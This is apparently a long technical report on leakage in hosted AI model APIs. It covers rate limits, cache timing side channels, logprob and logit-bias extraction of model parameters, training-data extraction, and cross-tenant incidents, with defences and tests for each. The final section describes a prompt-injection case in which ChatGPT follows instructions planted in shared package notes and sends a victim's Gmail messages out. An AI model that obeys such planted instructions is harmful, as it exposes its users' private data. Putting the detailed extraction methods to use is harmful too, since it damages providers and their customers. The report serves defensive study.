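# Rate Limits and User Isolation in AI Model APIs: Preventing Data Leakage and Testing the Defences

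## What an AI model API exposes and what can leak

An inference API lets a program send input to a hosted AI model and receive the model's output. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models this way. The model stays on the provider's machines, which many customers use at once, and customers pay by the amount of text they send and receive. The provider wants to keep the model to itself, and each customer wants to keep its text private from other customers.

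Encryption alone does not prevent leaks. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that the computation needs direct access to the customer's input and the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers set during training), and that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet fast enough for large models. The model and the customer's text are therefore readable on the same hardware at some point, and the service built around them determines who can see either.

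An account is the identity a provider uses to authenticate, bill and limit a customer, and one person or firm may hold many. A tenant is a customer, usually an organisation, whose data must stay separate from that of other customers on the same system. User isolation means the measures that stop one user or tenant from reading, inferring or affecting another's data. A rate limit caps how much an account may use in a short period, and a quota caps its total use over a longer period, such as a month.

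### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The service turns the logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The service picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one.

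Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of these probabilities (about −0.41 for the first token above). Some also accept a logit bias, a request setting that raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens. Adding 1 to the second token's logit in the example raises its probability from 0.24 to 0.47. Both features have ordinary uses, but they can also help customers infer the model's internal numbers, in some cases including its parameters.

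Before answering, many recent models write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work out the answer. Providers often hide or encrypt the trace.

For each token it processes, the model also computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it reuses for every later token, so the service stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. Processing a long prompt for the first time is slow and accounts for much of the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer.

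### The path of a request

A request arrives with an API key, and the service looks up which account the key belongs to. Under Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a customer can divide its organisation into workspaces, and each ordinary request runs in exactly one of them and reaches only that workspace's files, batches and skills. If a key is not tied to a workspace, the caller names one in the request, and the service must check its permission records to confirm that the key's owner has access. Customers share the system that holds the keys and permission records, and every later stage relies on the result of these checks.

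Many requests also pass through a gateway, a service that forwards customers' requests to model providers, sometimes under one shared provider account. When the account is shared, the provider sees a single customer where there may be hundreds, and only the gateway can isolate them from one another.

OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests, tokens and images per minute or per day, and whichever cap a customer reaches first applies. A request over the limit returns a 429 error. The limits apply to an organisation and its projects, so all the end users of one company's application share the same allowance. A separate monthly quota ranges from $100 of use on the free tier to $200,000 for customers who have paid $1,000. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its machines. Copying a model might count as abuse, but the page's own example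 is a flood of requests meant to overload the service. A limit chosen to prevent overload is not necessarily the right one to prevent copying.

After passing the rate limiter, the request enters the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the steps in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine (commercial providers' engines may differ in detail). The engine converts the prompt to tokens and places the request in a waiting queue. Before each run of the model, a scheduler selects requests, starting with those already producing output, and assigns them memory for their keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens. All requests draw on one pool of blocks. If the pool runs short, the engine may take blocks back from a low-priority request and recompute the contents later. Customers share the queue, the memory pool and processor time, so one customer's load can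 affect how long another's requests take.

Before computing anything, the engine consults the prompt cache, which holds stored intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) sets out how common engines find a match. The engine cuts the prompt into blocks and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each, mixing in the fingerprint of the block before:

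h(0) = H(block 0), and h(j) = H(h(j−1), block j).

Two prompts with the same opening produce the same fingerprints up to the block where they diverge. The fingerprints depend only on the tokens, not on who sent them, so one tenant's request can reuse blocks that another tenant's request created. A match shortens the time to first token, so an attacker who guesses a prompt can learn from the delay that somebody sent it recently, even though neither tenant receives the other's text.

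Engines can close this path with a "cache salt", which Gordic describes as an extra value that goes into the first block's fingerprint. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, a different salt changes all of them, so only requests with the same salt can share cached blocks. Sharing persists because it saves work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) presents SafeKV, which keeps some entries private and shares others, and reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of the stricter isolation schemes in its comparison. That is a best case from the system's own designers, but it gives some idea of how much strict isolation can reduce throughput.

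Providers isolate prompt caches at different levels. OpenAI does not share caches across organisations. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, its API has isolated caches by workspace since 5 February 2026, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI still isolate caches for Claude models by organisation. None of these boundaries separates the end customers of an application that sends all its requests from one organisation and one workspace. For such applications, OpenAI lets developers assign each customer a separate cache key, which it says helps prevent "cache-hit probing".

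The engine then joins the selected requests into a batch. In vLLM, the batch is one long sequence of tokens, with masks that restrict each request to its own part. Every request runs against the same parameters. A block table records where in memory each request's keys and values are stored. *BlockJack* (2026), a paper on attacks that corrupt this table, explains that reads and writes for block i of a user's sequence go to whichever physical block is listed in entry i of the table. Keeping two customers separate on the processor therefore depends largely on correct bookkeeping, because a wrong entry could point one customer's request at another customer's data.

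An API response contains the model's answer and often other data, such as token counts, the remaining rate-limit allowance and, on some APIs, logprobs. Anthropic also reports how many input tokens came from the cache, so a customer can tell whether a prompt matched cached content without timing the response. Each response goes to one customer, but some of its fields describe the model or a component that other customers also use.

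Last, the service writes logs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, and some API features store further data to work. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit security foundation, recommends logging inputs and outputs so that defenders can spot attacks on the model. More complete logs make it easier to catch people who copy the model, but they also increase the amount of customer text that someone might steal.

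### Two kinds of leak

Model leakage is the loss of something that belongs to the provider, which can be the model's parameters, training data, reasoning traces or capabilities. Model extraction means learning a model's parameters or reproducing its behaviour from its answers to queries. One way to reproduce a model's behaviour is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation is a standard method within a company, but it is a form of model extraction when an outsider does it without permission.

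Cross-user leakage occurs when an attacker obtains another customer's prompts, answers or files, either by receiving them or by inferring them from a side effect such as a delay.

Model leakage can occur even when every answer goes only to the account that requested it, because the attacker learns from the accumulated answers. Cross-user leakage requires information to pass from one customer to another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise treat data confidentiality and model confidentiality as independent goals that need separate designs, and a system may achieve one without the other.

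Training-data leakage can also expose one customer's data to another. If a provider trains a model on customers' prompts, another customer might extract those prompts from the model without touching any shared cache or file store. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. That policy prevents this kind of leak for customers who don't opt in, which no isolation measure in the serving system could do.

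### Which control addresses which leak

The first four rows below are model leakage and the others cross-user leakage. "Isolation" here means separation between accounts or tenants.

| What leaks | What the attacker needs | Does a rate limit address it? | Does isolation address it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Many queries, and fields or settings such as logprobs and logit bias | Partly: it slows the attack | No: the attacker uses only their own account |
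| Training data | Crafted prompts, sometimes only dozens | Barely | No |
| Reasoning traces | A response field or an answer that reveals the trace | Barely: one response may reveal one trace | No |
| Capabilities | A large, varied collection of answers | Partly: it adds time and cost | No: the answers are what the customer bought |
| Another customer's prompt, by inference | A shared cache and a good guess at the text | Partly: it slows the guessing | Yes, if cache entries are specific to a tenant |
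| Another customer's answer | A fault in a shared component, such as a wrong block-table entry | No | Yes, if it holds inside that component |
| Another customer's file | The file's identifier and a missing permission check | No: one request is enough | Yes: the permission check is the isolation |
| Another customer's document in a shared search index | A query that resembles the document, and no filter by tenant | No | Yes, if the search covers only the caller's documents |
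| Prompts held in logs | Staff access, or a break-in | No | No: it takes narrow access and short retention |

Rate limits cannot fix the fault in the row on files. If a service numbers its files in order and returns any file whose number the caller sends, a limit of one request a minute would still let a stranger collect 1,440 files a day. A tighter limit would reduce that number, but it would not hinder an attacker who wants one particular file. The fix is to compare the file's owner with the caller on every request. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to outside tools and data, applies the same rule inside the system. It recommends that each request carry a token that names its tenant, and that the model, the search component and the cache each check the token before serving any data.

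In the capabilities row, by contrast, nothing in the system is broken. A customer with a valid key sends permitted questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Even perfect isolation would not prevent this, because the customer receives only the answers to its own questions. A rate limit can slow the attack, because the attacker needs many queries, and OWASP estimates that the number grows with the diversity of inputs the copy has to handle. But the limit applies per account, and organised distillation campaigns use many accounts.

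Query counts also explain the weak entries for training data. OWASP says attacks of this type take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, and that attackers can often reuse standard working prompts. Few commercial limits would delay a few hundred requests for long.

### Enforcement tests and effectiveness tests

An enforcement test checks whether a control operates as specified. An effectiveness test measures how much still leaks when it does.

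Suppose a provider caps each account at 60 requests a minute to prevent model extraction. In the enforcement test, a tester sends 61 requests within a minute and the last one returns error 429, so the cap passes. The effectiveness test uses OWASP's illustrative attack, which needs 10,000 queries. At one query a minute, the rate in OWASP's example, the attack takes about seven days, which may be long enough for someone to notice. At 60 a minute, it finishes in under three hours without a rejected request, so the cap fails to prevent extraction even though it is enforced correctly.

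Testing whether the limiter enforces its stated rate needs to come before testing how effectively that rate limits leakage. If the limiter lets through twice the stated rate, the effectiveness test measures leakage at the wrong rate. Even at the right rate, the effectiveness test finds only a minimum for what can leak, because a better attack may extract more.

Isolation also needs both tests. Testers often plant a canary, a unique random string, in one account's data and then try to retrieve it from another. Retrieving the string proves a leak, but failing to retrieve it is evidence only about the routes they tried. It doesn't show whether the shared cache leaks information. An attacker can use that cache to confirm a guess at another customer's prompt, even though the text never leaves that customer's account.

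## What API responses reveal about the model

Until March 2024, OpenAI's customers could copy one layer of some of its models by combining two ordinary API features, logprobs and logit bias. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this with the company's permission in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI has since made the attack harder, so it is mostly of historical interest, but it shows how a harmless-looking response field can leak a model's parameters.

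### From logits to parameters

The last step of a language model is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g, and a matrix W converts that list into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W g

W has one row per token and h columns, where the hidden size h is much smaller than the vocabulary size. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192.

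Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns, where h is the model's hidden size. If h is 1,024, a list of 50,000 logits can vary in only 1,024 independent directions. An attacker who collects logit vectors for random prompts will find that the first 1,024 are independent and that each later one is a combination of those. The attacker can learn the hidden size by counting the independent vectors.

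To find the hidden size h, the attacker stacks n logit vectors, with n larger than h, as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times a hidden vector, so Q = W H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q (its number of independent columns) therefore cannot exceed h. In practice, rounding errors make all the columns appear independent, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which writes Q as U Σ Vᵀ. The diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how much Q varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. About h of them are large and the rest are close to zero, so the number of values before the sharpest drop gives the hidden size.

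Carlini and colleagues first tested their method for estimating a model's hidden size from its outputs on six open models, where they could check the answer. Five of the estimates were off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same decomposition also yields W "up to symmetries", meaning that U Σ equals W G for some unknown h-by-h matrix G. The attacker cannot determine G fully, because a model with a different W and a compensating change in its earlier layers would produce exactly the same outputs. When the researchers solved for the best-fitting G on the open models, the typical error per entry was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for randomly initialised weights.

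### Recovering logits that the API withheld

OpenAI's API returned logprobs rather than logit vectors, and only for the five most likely tokens. Logit bias gets around this limit, because a large enough bias B will put a token in the top five whatever its original score.

The returned values are still logprobs, which depend on the sum over the whole vocabulary, and the bias changes that sum. But the sum is the same for every token in one response, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one logprob from another. The attacker leaves the most likely token, R, without a bias and compares every other token i with it:

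z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B, where y is the returned logprob.

The three-token vocabulary from earlier has logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the API returns only the top two logprobs, an attacker can add a bias of 10 to the third token, which gives logprobs of about −0.0005 for the third token and −8.0005 for the first. The difference is 8, and subtracting the bias leaves −2, the true gap between their logits. The attacker learns only the gaps between logits, but these are enough to determine the probabilities, because adding a constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

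The reference token takes one of the five places, so each query yields four new logits. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a hidden size of 1,024, the count is:

- one logit vector: 50,000 / 4 = 12,500 queries
- enough vectors to recover W: 12,500 × 1,024 = 12.8 million queries

Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 20 million queries for OpenAI's ada, which has a hidden size of 1,024, so the estimate is in the right range. At 60 requests a minute, the estimated number of queries would take about 148 days. Finding only the hidden size, h, takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs slightly more than h logits from each prompt instead of all 50,000. Collecting 1,100 logits from each of 1,100 prompts would take about 300,000 queries.

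An attacker can also extract the same information with fewer requests. The researchers chose their biases so that the model wrote the same token m times in a row, and the API returned five logprobs at every position. One request then yields 4m logits, so m = 10 reduces the 12.8 million requests to 1.28 million. A cap on tokens limits this method better than a cap on requests, because the model still has to produce every token.

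### What it cost and what changed

The researchers attacked five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

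OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage and estimated the cost of recovering it for the others. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

For ada, W contains about 51 million numbers, a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the earlier layers are not simple matrix multiplications. They also know of no immediate practical harm from exposing this layer. However, the hidden size often correlates with a model's total size, which OpenAI had chosen to keep secret.

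A companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that use logprobs and logit bias together. Anthropic's API was never vulnerable because it didn't offer logit bias.

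The restriction means the attack needs more queries but doesn't rule it out. With logit bias alone, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it over its original top token. The bias at that point equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, which would raise the 12.8 million queries in the example to about 189 million. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering logit bias along with the logprob of the most likely token. With these, an attacker can find any other token's logprob by repeatedly halving the range of possible biases. Narrowing a range of 100 to 0.001 takes 17 queries. In that paper, the attacker uses logprobs to try to reconstruct a hidden prompt, such as a developer's private instructions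 to the model.

### The same access as an auditing tool

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. They call the h-dimensional space containing all of a model's outputs its "image". In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Because hidden sizes are usually powers of two, they guessed that the true size was 4,096 and that a few hundred faulty outputs had inflated the count. No published work has confirmed that guess, since Carlini and colleagues withheld their own figure.

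Their most important result for defenders is that once an attacker has extracted the image, about h logits determine all the others in any new output. In their example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size h of 4,096, the number of API calls per output falls from 25,000 to about 800. The attacker can also publish the image, which spares others the cost of extracting it. A provider that relies on that cost to deter attackers may therefore lose this protection after a single extraction.

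Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless argue that providers should consider keeping this access open. The image works as a fingerprint. In a test on saved versions of Pythia-70M, an open model, an output fitted the image of the version that produced it but not the images of the versions before and after. Customers could use this to detect unannounced changes. If the logits change while the image stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the image changes too, the provider has more likely retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company that resells an open model in breach of its licence. They also say that a competitor cannot use the hidden size to rebuild the model or improve its own.

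That argument is fairly convincing for parameters but less so for other leaks. Finlayson and colleagues accept that cheap access to full outputs also helps people who train copies or reconstruct hidden prompts, but they discount this because both threats already existed. A provider that worries about distillation has little reason to make distillation cheaper. It could limit access to approved auditors, but it could then serve them a different model from the public's, which is something an audit should catch. Some auditing doesn't need logit bias. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses ordinary logprobs to detect changes in models behind APIs.

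### Which APIs offer these fields now

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, still lists a logit bias between −100 and 100 and up to 20 logprobs per position. It also warns that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recorded what individual models return:

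| Model | Release | Logprobs returned per position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Up to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | Up to 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | None |
| All Claude models | – | None |

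*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that none of the three companies' current frontier models, including GPT-5.4, return logprobs. Configuration probably explains the difference from Hsiao's entry.

Documentation is a poor guide to whether a model returns logprobs. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented maximum of 20 for Google's Gemini interface, but the newest Gemini Pro models in Hsiao's table return none. It also lists maximums of 20 for DeepSeek and for Moonshot's Kimi as hosted by Cloudflare, and 5 for supported Qwen models from Alibaba. Sending a request to the exact model and checking the response is more reliable.

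*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives the broadest count, covering OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. Of 710 endpoints that answered a test request, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. Microsoft's Azure and Fireworks AI each returned 5 logprobs per token, xAI returned 8 and the others returned 20. The 23% figure does not measure how many models are open to the 2024 attack, because all of Carlini and colleagues' methods also need logit bias. The attack also does not matter for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters.

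### Training data in ordinary answers

A model can write out training data in its answer, so extracting that data requires none of these fields. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever. After hundreds of repetitions, the model often drifted into unrelated text, some of it copied verbatim from its training data.

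OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of web text and counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched it. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9% contained memorised examples.

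The same model had looked safe in a milder test, in which the researchers gave it random snippets of web text to continue. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to memorised passages, a lower rate than for any of the open models they tested. The repeated-word prompt raised the rate about 150-fold, and repeating "company" produced training data 164 times as often as repeating "know". A low leak rate in a test may therefore result more from the choice of prompts than from the model.

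Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days for a fix before publishing. They then considered it safe to share, which suggests that the prompt had become less dangerous. But blocking a prompt does not remove the memorised text from the model's parameters, and another prompt may still extract it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim book passages from later commercial models and, in a few cases, whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

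Changing the API's fields would do little to prevent this leak. A provider can remove personal data before training or check outputs for long matches with the training set. Removing duplicate documents, another common suggestion, made no clear difference in the open models that Nasr and colleagues tested. Memorised text made up 0.596% of the output of Pythia 6.9B trained on deduplicated data and 0.548% for the ordinary version.

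### How often such leaks happen

The argument that poor API design causes leaks relies on demonstrations of this kind and the disclosures that followed. These are good evidence that the leaks are possible, because OpenAI confirmed the hidden sizes, and Nasr and colleagues matched the passages they extracted to real web text. Other people could probably find such flaws too. Two teams discovered the logit weakness at about the same time, and in August 2023 several people noticed the odd effect of repeated words without realising that the output was training data.

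Much less is known about how often anyone has used these attacks for gain. No survey appears to measure it, and one would be hard to carry out because the attacks consist of requests that the API permits, so the provider may never recognise them. The OpenRouter count shows how many endpoints return a field that could leak something, not the rate of leakage.

### Reviewing an API field by field

Because the rate of leakage is unknown, a provider has to weigh what each field could reveal against what customers would lose without it. The treatments below are judgements based on the attacks above and, for error messages, on general security practice.

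| Field | What it gives away | Who needs it | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprobs | Gaps between logits, clues to hidden prompts, richer data for training a copy | Evaluators, researchers, auditors | Coarsen: return few tokens, and never together with logit bias |
| Logit bias | The logit of any token, even without logprobs | Developers who ban words or constrain the output | Remove, or replace with a list of banned tokens |
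| Seed and system fingerprint | Whether two answers came from the same version of the system | Developers who need to reproduce a result | Coarsen: one label per announced version |
| Error messages | Filter rules, internal limits, whether a file exists | Anyone fixing a failed request | Coarsen: fixed codes without internal detail |
| Token counts | The length of hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, and cache hits | Customers checking their bills | Keep totals; restrict cache counts to the caller's own cache |
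| Reasoning traces | Worked solutions that suit the training of a copy | Developers finding out why an answer was wrong | Restrict: return a summary or nothing |

Logprobs are the hardest case. Lowering the maximum from 20 to 5 means the 2024 attack recovers 4 new logits per query instead of 19, but it does less to hide the model's probabilities from someone training a copy. A cap hides least where the model is most confident, because the returned tokens then account for most of the probability. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much remains hidden. If the five returned probabilities add up to 0.98, the hidden tokens have a combined probability of 0.02, and any two distributions that fit the response differ by at most 0.02 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any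 set of tokens).

Logprobs can also leak the input. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model answers a question about an image, its top logits can reveal details of the image unrelated to the question. This could matter for an application that adds a private image to the prompt and passes the logprobs on to its users.

Removing logprobs has drawbacks, though they may be shrinking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* had to drop 13 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty when testing the three companies' models. Five of those methods rely on logits, and the others need internal data that no frontier API returns. People who use one model to grade another's work have also relied on logprobs for finer scores. They may lose little, because Hsiao found that asking newer GPT models to state their confidence gave more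 reliable scores on subjective tasks than logprobs did.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would keep some of its uses and stop their attack. The provider should compute any logprobs before applying the ban. Otherwise, banning a token raises the probabilities of all the others, and an attacker can use the size of the rise to calculate how likely the banned token was. In the three-token example, banning the third token raises the first token's probability from 0.67 to 0.73, which implies that the third had a probability of 0.09. In a large vocabulary, most tokens are so unlikely that the change would be too small to measure, so this leak is narrower than the original.

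"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" considers a rate limit as a defence against its attack. Even finding the model's hidden size, h, requires at least h logits for each prompt, so the provider could cap the number of logit-bias requests that use the same prompt. But an attacker can spread those requests over several accounts, so the provider would have to count each prompt across all customers. The resulting record of everyone's queries would be a privacy risk and would weaken the separation between users.

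Seeds and fingerprints matter less, and OpenAI has marked both as deprecated. A fingerprint could still have helped Finlayson and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different logprobs for identical requests, probably because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They used one of the five logprobs in each response to tell the copies apart. If a fingerprint had identified the copy, they would have needed about a quarter fewer calls. Other sampling settings are worth checking too, since Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted control of temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are, could leak logits over many queries.

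Error messages can reveal more about other customers than about the model. If an API returns "forbidden" for another tenant's file and "not found" for a file that doesn't exist, a caller can find out which identifiers are in use. Returning the same error in both cases prevents this. Naming the filter rule behind a refusal helps honest developers, but it also helps attackers work out what to rephrase.

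Customers need exact token counts to check their bills, so a provider can't make them much less precise, even though they reveal some hidden structure. Carlini and colleagues put the fixed overhead of a gpt-3.5-turbo request at seven tokens, and OpenAI's responses now include a separate count of reasoning tokens. That count reveals the length of the model's reasoning but not its content, which would be valuable to someone training a copy.

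## How one user's data reaches another, and how to test for it

One customer's text can reach another only through something the two share, and customers of an inference service share almost everything. Most of the leaks disclosed so far came from ordinary software around the model, such as a pool of network connections or a public storage bucket. Ordinary security tests can find many of these faults, but the results are harder to interpret because a language model can invent text that looks like somebody else's prompt.

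### Where a service keeps customers' data

The table lists the places where an inference service holds customers' data. A retrieval index stores documents so that the service can search them by meaning and add relevant passages to a prompt. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that fits a shared model to one customer's task.

| Place | What it holds | Typical isolation failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
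| File, conversation and job stores | Uploads, chat histories, queued work | The service returns an object to anyone who sends its identifier |
| Session stores and connection pools | Logins, recently used account data, open connections | A reused connection delivers a reply meant for someone else |
| Proxies | Answers on their way to customers | The proxy matches an answer to the wrong request |
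| Retrieval indexes | Customers' documents | A search runs without a tenant filter |
| Fine-tuned models and adapters | Parameters trained on one customer's data | The service loads the wrong adapter, or strangers can read the file |
| Tool containers | Code, files and data from connected apps | Containers of different customers can reach the same writable service |
| Prompt caches | Intermediate results for recent prompts | A fast reply confirms a guess at someone's prompt |
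| Batches and processor memory | Requests in progress | A wrong index or uncleared memory exposes another request |
| Logs | Prompts, answers, error reports | Too many people can read the storage |

### Answers delivered to the wrong customer

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a fast data store. OpenAI kept copies of user information there to avoid querying its main database for every request. The fault worked as follows:

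1. The server takes an open connection from a shared pool and requests user A's data.
2. Something cancels the request before the server reads the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool with A's reply still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the same connection for user B and reads the first reply in line, which is A's.

B usually saw an error because the leftover reply was the wrong type of data, but when the type matched, B saw A's data. The bug became serious at 1 a.m. on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's servers caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over nine hours, it may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes that very few people's data actually reached someone else.

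OpenAI patched the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The check was at least as important as the patch, because it works whichever bug delivers the wrong data and the library proved hard to repair. The programming blog selfboot.cn (2023) describes several attempts at a fix, and a developer's comment reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* reports that the problem still occurred in version 4.5.3.

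Google had a similar fault in Vertex AI, its service for using models from Google and other companies. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) reports that on 23 September 2025 the company discovered that a "limited amount" of streamed answers had gone to the wrong recipients. The fault was triggered by the HTTP header "Expect: 100-continue", which a client uses to check that the server will accept a request before sending the body. Some internal proxies mishandled requests with this header and got out of sync with the stream, so they sent the answer to one request as the answer to a later one.

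The fault affected Claude, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and other third-party models, but not Google's own Gemini. Google fixed it for Claude on 26 September and for all affected models by 28 September, then published the bulletin on 21 October. Customers who had deployed their own models were safe if they used dedicated or private endpoints.

In both cases, a leftover or misplaced reply caused later replies to be matched to the wrong requests. A safer design gives every request a unique identifier, copies it into the reply and rejects any reply that carries a different one. This works only if every component along the path preserves the identifier. Neither fault needed an attacker, and a tester who sent one ordinary request at a time would probably have missed both.

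### Files, links and searches

Meta fixed a bug that let users of its Meta AI chatbot read other people's prompts and answers, according to a 2025 report in the AI Incident Database. Sandeep Hodkasia, who found the bug, told TechCrunch that he had changed a number in a request and received a stranger's prompt. Long random identifiers would be impractical to guess, but identifiers also appear in logs and support tickets, so the service still has to check that the user owns the data they request.

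Sharing features deliberately skip that check. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reported that shared Claude conversations appeared in Google search results in July 2026. Anyone with the link could open such a conversation, so this was not strictly an isolation failure. But people who share a link with one colleague may not expect a search engine to find it. A test of sharing should check whether search engines can index the page and whether the link stops working after its owner withdraws it.

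An ownership check also doesn't help when the attacker's code runs in the victim's own session. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* describes a flaw that Parameter Labs found in ChatGPT's website. The attacker shared a public chat containing a chart, and the component that drew the chart also loaded a mathematics library that accepted commands without proper checks. When a logged-in victim opened the chat, the attacker's script could read all the victim's private conversations, because the server treated its requests as the victim's own. OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days after the report.

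An application should filter every search of a retrieval index by the current tenant, and the typical mistake is to forget the filter in one place. Pan, in *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure*, says that most teams check that a tenant can find its own documents, but almost none check that it can't find anyone else's. Pan gives no figures, but the two tests are easy to confuse, and only the second would reveal a missing filter.

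Model files carry a further risk, because loading one can run code. Many Python models use a format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. The Hacker News (2026) describes how Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, exploited this in Google's Vertex AI. A flaw in Google's software library for customers let an attacker redirect a victim's upload to a storage bucket the attacker controlled. Vertex AI read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, but Unit 42's program replaced it with a malicious model within 1.4 seconds, and the model's code then ran inside Google's serving container.

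The code stole an access token that also worked for other models in the same "tenant project", a project that Google owns and uses to run parts of the service for a customer. The attack crossed from one customer to another through the upload, and the overly broad token increased the damage. Pan gives a second-hand account of a similar attack from April 2024, in which researchers at the security company Wiz used pickle files and misconfigured containers to reach other customers' private models on an AI hosting platform.

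SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation* describes earlier research in which researchers with limited access to Vertex AI extracted every model stored in an environment and reached its adapter files. The theft took place within one environment, but it would matter to a company that keeps several of its own customers' models in one place. A platform should treat each uploaded model as a hostile program and give its container a token that works only for that model.

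### Tools, processor memory and logs

Some AI assistants run code in containers, which are sealed-off environments on a shared machine. OpenAI blocked direct traffic between the containers of different ChatGPT accounts, but all of them could reach one internal service for installing software packages. Check Point Research found that a container could attach notes to a package on that service and that any other container could read them. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers split larger data into chunks and reassembled it in another account.

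To steal data, the attacker had to get the victim to open a shared conversation or submit a prompt that told ChatGPT to look for instructions in those notes. In the demonstration, ChatGPT followed the instructions, fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's session could collect it. OpenAI has since closed this route. A test that only tried to connect one container directly to another would have missed it, so testers also need to list every service that both containers can reach and try writing to each from one container and reading from the other.

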